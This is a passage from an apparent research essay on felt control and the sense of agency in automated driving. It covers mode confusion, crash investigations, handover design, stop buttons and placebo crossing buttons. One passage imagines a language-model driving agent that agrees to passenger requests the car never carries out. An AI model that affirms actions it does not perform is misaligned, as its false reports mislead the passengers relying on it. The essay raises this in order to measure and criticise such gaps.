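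Too much trust explains the test-track crashes and the braking experiment well, since drivers in both had seen a system work reliably. Low felt control could explain the braking experiment only if reliability reduces felt control. Vantrepotte and colleagues found weaker intentional binding with more reliable systems, which is consistent with this, but a 2025 experiment found higher ratings of control with more reliable warnings. The trust explanation does not depend on which finding is right.

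Drivers can also be wrong about what the car is doing. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive on a public highway near Gothenburg in a car that offered manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. At Level 3, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car. Five participants took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, although they were supposed to keep them on. Three accidentally switched Level 2 off with a pedal and did not understand why it had stopped. After a takeover request, three were unsure which mode they were in, and two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, but they were driving manually.

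Mode confusion can itself lower felt control, since a driver who thinks the car is still steering may not feel that she is steering. The remedy is to correct her belief about the mode, because she could feel more in control in general and still not know when she alone is steering.

Low control does not always make people inattentive, either. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight Dutch driving assessors in a mock Level 3 car in real traffic jams. While the system was active, the assessors did none of the steering and were free to take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept monitoring and stayed ready to intervene. They were experts on a short drive who had to think aloud, so ordinary commuters might behave differently after a month.

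### When drivers feel too much in control

Increasing felt control could itself be dangerous if it makes drivers overconfident. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) studied felt control and risk with a computer game. Participants earned a little money for each pump of a virtual balloon but lost that balloon's money if it burst, so more pumps meant more risk. Following convention, the researchers counted pumps only on balloons that did not burst.

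In the first experiment, 55 people averaged 17.0 pumps when they inflated the balloon themselves and 14.8 when the computer did it and they only decided when to stop. In the second, with 43 people, the computer always did the pumping, but participants had different amounts of control over how it started. They rated their control at 5.12 out of 7 when they chose both the key and the moment, and at 3.77 when the computer started by itself. Average pumps fell from 21.7 with low automation to 20.5 with high automation.

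Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces felt control, which in turn reduces risk-taking. This is nearly the opposite of the misuse chain, in which losing felt control makes people less safe. But someone who stops watching the road has not necessarily chosen to take a risk, so the game is more relevant to overconfidence than to monitoring.

Their causal claim is also weaker than their statistics make it appear. Participants rated their control after each balloon, and the analysis included only balloons that had not burst, so more pumps always meant more money. People may have felt more in control because they had just won more. Felt control was also highest when participants chose both the key and the moment, but the number of pumps in that condition did not differ significantly from the others.

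In the third experiment, 51 people received a warning on 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons. With more frequent warnings, felt control rose from 3.46 to 3.91 and pumps from 32.5 to 37.4. But the warning always came at about half the balloon's capacity, so someone who saw it at 30 pumps could safely continue to about 54. Pumping more after a warning was therefore sensible and not necessarily riskier. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly.

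Chen and Zhang describe better evidence from earlier experiments with the same game. Researchers varied the delay between a pump and its result, which changes felt control without giving participants any useful information. People took more risks when the result was immediate, including in one experiment where they had not noticed the delay.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to driving. Chen and Zhang also cite a simulator study as evidence that extensive automation can *increase* risky driving. In the 2021 experiment by Wen and colleagues, the men who received hidden braking help rated their own driving higher when the system had helped them, and felt just as much in control. A driver who takes credit for the car's quick braking might follow other cars more closely, including in a rented car without the system. Ueda and colleagues' participants likewise felt no less in control when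 a computer removed 90% of their error, so people can report high control while contributing very little.

### Crashes on public roads

Crash investigations can show whether inattention and late takeovers occur outside the laboratory. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent almost three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, and closed the case in April 2024. It reviewed 956 reported crashes, set about half of them aside, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

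- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- In 145, the car left the road where tyre grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

In 59 of the crashes that NHTSA examined in more detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. This is good evidence that drivers using partial automation sometimes fail to react to hazards they had ample time to see. The 111 accidental disengagements look more like mode confusion, because only the driver could have been steering.

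The investigation could not establish what these drivers had felt. A count of crashes also does not measure the rate per kilometre or the number of crashes the system prevented. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. It found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Drivers' inattention may cancel out the benefits of steady steering, or the system may have little effect either way.

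More recent investigations examine the systems' behavior as well as drivers' lapses. In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, which it had opened after fatal night-time collisions with stationary cars. In October 2025, it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, also a Level 2 system despite its name, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. That investigation was partly about whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. If a car suddenly turns into the wrong lane, even a driver who feels fully in control may react too late.

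So few Level 3 cars are in use that crash statistics cannot yet show how well backup drivers respond to takeover requests on ordinary roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems because of weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

### Cars in which nobody takes over

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to take over, so the misuse chain breaks at its third step, however little control the passenger feels. The same applies to a private Level 4 car with a steering wheel if it can stop safely when its owner ignores a request to drive.

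Waymo's robotaxis have the longest record. According to Fortune's November 2026 report, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that the cars were involved in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities.

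Waymo's record shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers while its occupants have almost no control over the driving. Most of the human drivers in the comparison were presumably steering and braking for themselves, with the felt control of ordinary driving, yet they crashed more often. This does not show that low felt control makes travel safer, because the software was driving and the passengers' feelings had no influence on it.

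Elliot Slade's ride through the construction zone shows that such a car can still be dangerous, but a more engaged passenger could not have steered around the cones. If a remote operator had been responsible for intervening, the chain might have applied to that operator, who could have been watching several uneventful rides at once and reacted late to the one in trouble.

Low felt control could also cause harm if a frightened passenger who sees no way to influence the car opens the door in moving traffic, or gets out on a motorway as soon as the car stops. The cause would be fear rather than misplaced reliance. A working stop button that the passenger knew about would probably do more to prevent this than a stronger feeling of driving the car.

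## Designing vehicles for an accurate sense of agency

A dummy stop button could make a passenger feel as much in control as a working one until she needed to stop. Whether designers should care about the difference depends on what they want felt control to match. Fernández Llorca and Gómez define calibration as adapting the agency a person perceives "to a point where no disuse or misuse occurs". Under this definition, the target is the person's behaviour, whether or not their feeling of control is accurate.

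### Good behaviour or a true belief

Designers could instead aim to make drivers feel as much control as they actually have. Often this makes no difference, because an accurate belief also leads to good behaviour. For example, a driver who knows that lane centring has switched off will usually steer.

In a 2021 simulator experiment by Wen and colleagues, drivers felt just as much in control of their speed when the car secretly braked for them as when they did all the braking. Nobody crashed, so their behaviour in the simulator gave no reason to adjust their felt control. But they felt more in control than they were, so a design aiming for accuracy would have to reduce that feeling.

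Pedestrians could pose the opposite problem. If driverless cars always stop for pedestrians, a pedestrian can halt one by stepping into the road, so an accurate sense of agency would be strong. Fernández Llorca and Gómez worry that pedestrians who know this will step out whenever they like and slow the traffic. To discourage this, designers might have to make pedestrians feel they have less control than they do.

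The behavioural target may also be impossible to meet at any level of felt control. A nervous driver might refuse to use lane centring unless she feels firmly in charge, but that feeling might lead her to overestimate how much of the steering she is doing and drive too fast. Designers can also check behaviour only in the situations they test, and a false belief that is harmless in those situations may be dangerous in others.

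An accurate sense of agency is hard to define, because a felt-control rating of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent in braking force. A workable definition would require that people's felt control rise and fall with their actual control, and that they can correctly say whether they or the car is steering, braking and choosing the route. Meeting it would not ensure that drivers pay attention, since a driver using Level 2 automation may correctly feel that the car is steering and still look at her phone.

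It seems best for designers to aim for good driver behaviour, but only in ways that keep drivers' sense of agency accurate. They can also change how much control drivers actually have instead of how much they feel they have, as shared steering did in the Delft simulator study.

### Braking as the driver would have braked

The braking experiment is the best example of assistance that preserves felt control in a car-like setting. Each man drove 40 short trials, half with the hidden assistance. The car that cut in slowed instantly from 80 km/h to either 46.8 km/h (low risk) or 28.8 km/h (high risk). A vehicle in the opposite lane kept the men from swerving, so they had to brake.

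For about 4 seconds, the system braked whenever the driver's car was going faster than the car ahead, whether or not the driver touched the pedal. It started braking about 0.6 seconds sooner than a driver would. In the high-risk trials, the gap was closing at almost 9 metres per second, so braking just as hard but 0.6 seconds sooner would leave about 5 metres more between the cars.

In the seconds after the help ended, drivers held their speed more steadily than in the manual trials, but their distance was not significantly steadier. Their felt control did not detectably change (p = 0.888).

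Wen and colleagues attribute this to a shared intention. When the driver wants to slow down and the car slows down, the driver has little reason to look for another cause. A lane correction that turns the wheel while the driver is looking at a road sign is different, because the driver had no matching intention.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The system never acted against the drivers' wishes, so the study cannot show how a conflict would have affected their ratings. The help was also brief, and the drivers may not have recognized it as help. With 19 participants, the study could have missed a modest drop in felt control. The Toyota Research Institute funded the work and employed one of its authors, but had no part as funder in the design or analysis.

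A car on the road would have to do several things that the simulator made easy:

1. Infer what the driver is about to do. In the experiment, the instructions settled this. On a motorway, a glance in the mirror may or may not precede a lane change.
2. Do the same thing, only sooner or more smoothly.
3. Stop helping once the driver's own input is enough.
4. Explain itself when it has to act against her wishes, preferably with the reason ("obstacle ahead") and not just the action.

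Such a car could still correct the driver's belief about what had happened. After an emergency stop, the screen might show that the car had started braking 0.6 seconds before she did. She would still feel in control during the manoeuvre, and would learn afterwards what the car had done. Knowing about the car's help might not spoil the feeling next time, since people in Inoue and colleagues' experiment felt more in control with a computer's help even when they knew about it.

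### When the driver starts the handover

A backup driver usually takes back the wheel because the car prompts her to. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) compared these prompted handovers with ones that drivers started themselves. Each of the 16 participants completed 12 simulated motorway trials. In each trial, the car drove for the first five minutes while the participant searched for arrows on a laptop. The participant then took over the steering, and the car continued to control the speed.

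In some trials, a recorded voice said "Please, take over". In others, participants had to take over once they had completed 280 searches. They requested control by putting their hands on the wheel and pressing a button.

| Measure | Car started the handover | Driver started it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to request control | 4.98 s | 9.51 s |
| 95th percentile of that time | 7.99 s | 33.62 s |
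| Steering effort against strong lane keeping | 100 | 146 |
| Rated workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.42 | 4.80 |

The slower start is not necessarily a fault. Drivers who started the handover kept their hands on the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button, and Maggi and colleagues think they were checking whether they were ready. These drivers also resisted the car's guidance more. When the car started the handover, some drivers seemed to assume that it was still in control and let it steer.

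The comparison has limitations. Participants "started" a handover when a counter reached a set number, so they did not really decide when to drive. Timing also began at different events, either the voice message or the moment participants stopped searching. Once participants had full control, their lane keeping did not differ significantly.

Maggi and colleagues also varied how much the car continued to steer during the handover, from strongly to not at all. Participants adapted their steering to these differences, but their ratings of their own steering authority did not differ significantly between versions, averaging 5.1 out of 7. This fails the accuracy target, because their considered judgement barely followed their actual control.

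When participants later had to change lanes, sometimes with another vehicle in the blind spot, they crashed half as often if the preceding phase of the handover had lasted 15 seconds rather than 2.

A car approaching the end of its operating area could therefore announce this several minutes ahead, let the driver choose when to take over, and then gradually fade out its own steering. This could take about a kilometre of road at 70 miles an hour, based on the 33.62 seconds that the slowest drivers took. A sudden failure would leave no time for this, so the car would still have to issue an urgent takeover request.

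Choosing the moment does not prove that a driver is ready, either. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. She glances up and replies, "I'm ready", which may mean that she has understood the scene or only that she is cooperating.

### What a passenger can ask for

A passenger at Level 4 can still make requests, and the simplest is to stop. EU rules already entitle occupants to request a safe stop. A good stop button would light up at once to show that the press had registered. A screen would then show whether the car was going to stop and where, for instance "stopping in 150 metres, after the junction". If the car could not carry out the request, the screen would display the reason and offer a link to a human operator.

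The immediate response matters because people may judge a control by how quickly it responds rather than by how well it works. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Long wait times may cause walkers to bypass pedestrian crossing beacons* describes two devices that warn drivers when a pedestrian presses a button. The first immediately signals drivers to yield, while the second goes through two yellow warning phases before telling them to stop. Pedestrians are more likely to use the first, although it is less effective at making drivers stop. A taxi passenger might similarly give up on a stop button that works well but seems to do nothing for five seconds.

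The car should also be clear about whether it will follow a request about the route or a manoeuvre. "Avoid the motorway" is easy to follow. "Don't overtake" may be reasonable behind a lorry but not behind a broken-down van, so the car should be able to accept the request in general and announce when it makes an exception.

Passengers could make such requests by talking to a driving agent built on a language model. Feng distinguishes three human roles in such a car: giving goals and preferences, conversing with the agent, and being available to drive. A driverless-taxi passenger has only the first two. The software she talks to may not drive the car, since a separate component can have final control over what the vehicle does.

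This creates a new way to feel control without having it. Suppose a passenger with a bad back asks the car to take speed bumps slowly, and the agent agrees, but the request never reaches the component that sets the speed. Feng warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence without changing the system's competence. Developers could measure the gap by comparing the agent's replies with the car's behavior. If the agent agreed to 90 requests and the car carried out only 60 of them, a passenger who relied on the replies would overestimate her influence by half.

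Passengers can enjoy talking to a car without accepting its limits. Feng cites a 2024 study by Stampf, Colley and colleagues in which passengers negotiated with a car through a language model. The passengers gave favourable ratings but also tried to get round the car's refusal to speed. Giving passengers less control is the right design in this case, provided that the refusal is unmistakable.

It is less clear how much information a car should show without being asked. In *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 online participants a series of pictures of a car journey. Half saw only navigation and speed, while the others also saw everything the car was processing and what it recommended. In one story, another car cut in on a motorway, and in the other, the participant's car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school came into view.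 After each scene, participants chose what they would do, from taking over completely (Level 0) to checking their phone (Level 3).

More information raised trust and comfort slightly. It helped most when the car slowed down for no visible reason, and only then did it significantly raise the level of automation people accepted. Otherwise, the level they accepted depended mainly on the setting, and was higher in the suburb than on the motorway.

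The study did not measure felt control, and its participants imagined themselves as drivers, so it provides little direct evidence about passengers. However, a few participants brought up control unprompted. A shorter paper on the study, *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), takes its title from one of these comments. Another participant thought the car was doing its job but would have been happier with the option of taking over, which information on a display cannot provide.

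### Pedestrians and the missing driver

A pedestrian at a crossing often looks at the driver before stepping out. If he looks back, he has probably seen her, and if he then slows down or waves, she knows he will let her go. She can also influence him, for example by stepping to the kerb, and watch whether he responds. Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe this as a negotiation that affects her sense of agency.

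A pedestrian has no driver to look at in a driverless car, so designers have proposed external displays to replace the exchange between them, including text on the bodywork, coloured lights, laser projections on the road, spoken messages and alerts to the pedestrian's phone. These could indicate that the car has detected her or that it is going to stop. She may be hurt if she thinks the car will stop when it has only detected her.

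A pedestrian would learn little about her own influence from a sign that always reads "stopping for pedestrians". A light that came on as she stepped to the kerb would be closer to eye contact, because it would respond to something she did. To be accurate, the light would have to depend on the car's plan to yield, not just on a camera detecting her.

It is unknown whether such a light would restore her felt control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez leave the question to future research and cite no measurement of pedestrians' felt control around automated cars. Tanevska and colleagues describe virtual-reality work by Hou and colleagues (2020) in which displays could make cyclists more confident about merging into a lane but also risked making them over-reliant. Confidence is not the same as felt control, but the risk of over-reliance probably applies to pedestrians too, since a woman who learns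 to wait for the light may forget to check the car behind.

### A flash that answers a key press

A signal that responds to a person's action can make them feel in control of things they did not cause. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, showed this with a version of their earlier task, in which people press a key to stop a moving circle. In the first two experiments, the key had no effect on the stop in 90 of the 105 trials in each block, and participants knew the computer would often stop the circle.

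On half of these automatic trials, something flashed, but the flash had no effect on the stop. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt that they had stopped the circle themselves. Each of the three experiments had 24 new participants.

| Who stopped the circle | What flashed | Felt control without flash | With flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | The circle, at the key press | 5.82 | 6.08 |
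| Computer | The circle, at a random moment | 5.91 | 5.54 |
| Computer (second experiment) | The circle, at the key press | 5.07 | 5.51 |
| Computer (second experiment) | A square above the circle, at the key press | 4.97 | 5.16 (not significant) |
| Participant, after a 100 ms delay (third experiment) | The circle, at the key press | 6.44 | 6.30 (not significant) |

The flash raised felt control only when the circle itself flashed in response to the key press. A flash at a random moment lowered felt control, so the effect was not just due to drawing attention to the circle. When participants actually stopped the circle, the flash made no significant difference, even with delays of up to 500 ms.

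Nakashima and Kumada suggest that people who know about the automation wonder whether the system caused the stop, and that the flash makes them less inclined to think it did. People who know that they are in control have no reason to wonder whether the system caused it.

The effect is small, less than half a point on the scale, but it makes felt control less accurate. In the first experiment, participants rated their control at 6.80 when they had stopped the circle themselves, which was 0.98 points higher than for automatic stops without a flash and 0.72 points higher than for automatic stops with one. In the second experiment, the flash reduced the difference from 1.40 to 0.96. The flash therefore removed between a quarter and a third of the difference in ratings between real and automatic stops.

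Nakashima and Kumada also found that people whose felt control had fallen most under automation tended to benefit most from the flash (a correlation of 0.43). They suggest that it might suit operators who feel especially uninvolved. But they calculated both the fall and the gain by subtracting the same rating, given for automatic stops without a flash. A rating that was low by chance would make both look large, so at least part of the correlation may be an artefact.

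Such signals could be useful in cars because a driver who feels involved may stay attentive and take over more quickly, but the experiments did not test this. Participants also had to press a key on every trial, and Nakashima and Kumada say that the method would not help someone who only supervises. It would therefore not help in much of Level 2 and Level 3 driving. They also warn that a false sense of control could make people careless and cause accidents, and that designers might use it to deceive them.

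If a dashboard icon lit up whenever a driver touched the brake, but the car was doing most of the braking, she might come to believe that a light touch stops the car quickly. She might then press too gently when the assistance was off. An icon that showed how much of the braking was hers would respond just as promptly without misleading her.

### Do placebo buttons work?

Some crossing buttons do nothing because the lights run on a timer. By 2004, fewer than 750 of New York City's 3,250 buttons still worked. Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider it proven that the sense of agency from such buttons prevents improper crossings, but their only source is a 2013 work by McRaney, a popular writer on psychology. An article on his website, You Are Not So Smart, compared such buttons to "superstitions, or ancient rituals", according to Gizmodo.

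Tal Oron-Gilad, a researcher who has studied behaviour at crossings, says that pedestrians who press the button are less likely to cross before the green signal. But the button may not be the cause, because patient people may be more likely both to press it and to wait.

Huang and Zegeer (2001), in *An Evaluation of Illuminated Pedestrian Push Buttons in Windsor, Ontario*, filmed pedestrians at four junctions before and after the city installed buttons that lit up when pressed. If feeling that the button had worked made people more patient, more of them should have waited for the walk signal. Among those who arrived on red and pressed the button, 72.3% waited with the old buttons and 67.8% with the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than one pedestrian in five pressed the button at all.

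By contrast, at two busy junctions in Miami Beach, buttons that responded with a light and a sound increased the share of people who pressed and then waited. The sound may explain why the results differed, or the junctions may have been too dissimilar to compare.

Neither result settles whether placebo buttons work, because most of these buttons were real. At one crossing in Windsor, though, the button was redundant because the walk signal appeared in every cycle, and about a fifth of pedestrians pressed it. It is too strong to call the placebo claim proven until researchers compare similar timed crossings with and without a dummy button and count how many people cross on red at each.

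99% Invisible argues that placebo buttons do little harm and may do some good, if only by giving people something to do while they wait. That is a fair defence at a pedestrian crossing, where the light will change whether or not anyone presses the button. A pedestrian who wrongly thinks she caused the change still gets to cross at about the same time.

Even there, the deception may do harm. Windsor fitted its lights because residents kept reporting working buttons as broken when the walk signal did not come quickly. Dummy buttons could strengthen the suspicion that buttons don't work. According to WHYY's *Streetsplainer*, most of central Philadelphia has no crossing buttons, and those elsewhere are generally supposed to work. The city also has some placebos, however, and a pedestrian who has learned that one button does nothing may not bother to press the next, even where the walk signal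 depends on it.

The philosopher Julian Baggini sees no need to remove the buttons but asks for more honesty about what they do, according to the BBC's *Does pressing the pedestrian crossing button actually do anything?* Designers can turn his advice into a test by asking whether a control would still serve its purpose if people knew how it worked. A light that confirms a real request passes. The flash in the laboratory passes in part, since it raised felt control even in people who knew that the computer often stopped the circle. A dummy stop button in a taxi fails, because it comforts passengers only as long as they believe it works. Unlike crossing lights, which change on their own, the taxi will not stop by itself when a passenger needs it to, and she may lose seconds pressing the button when she could have been calling the operator.
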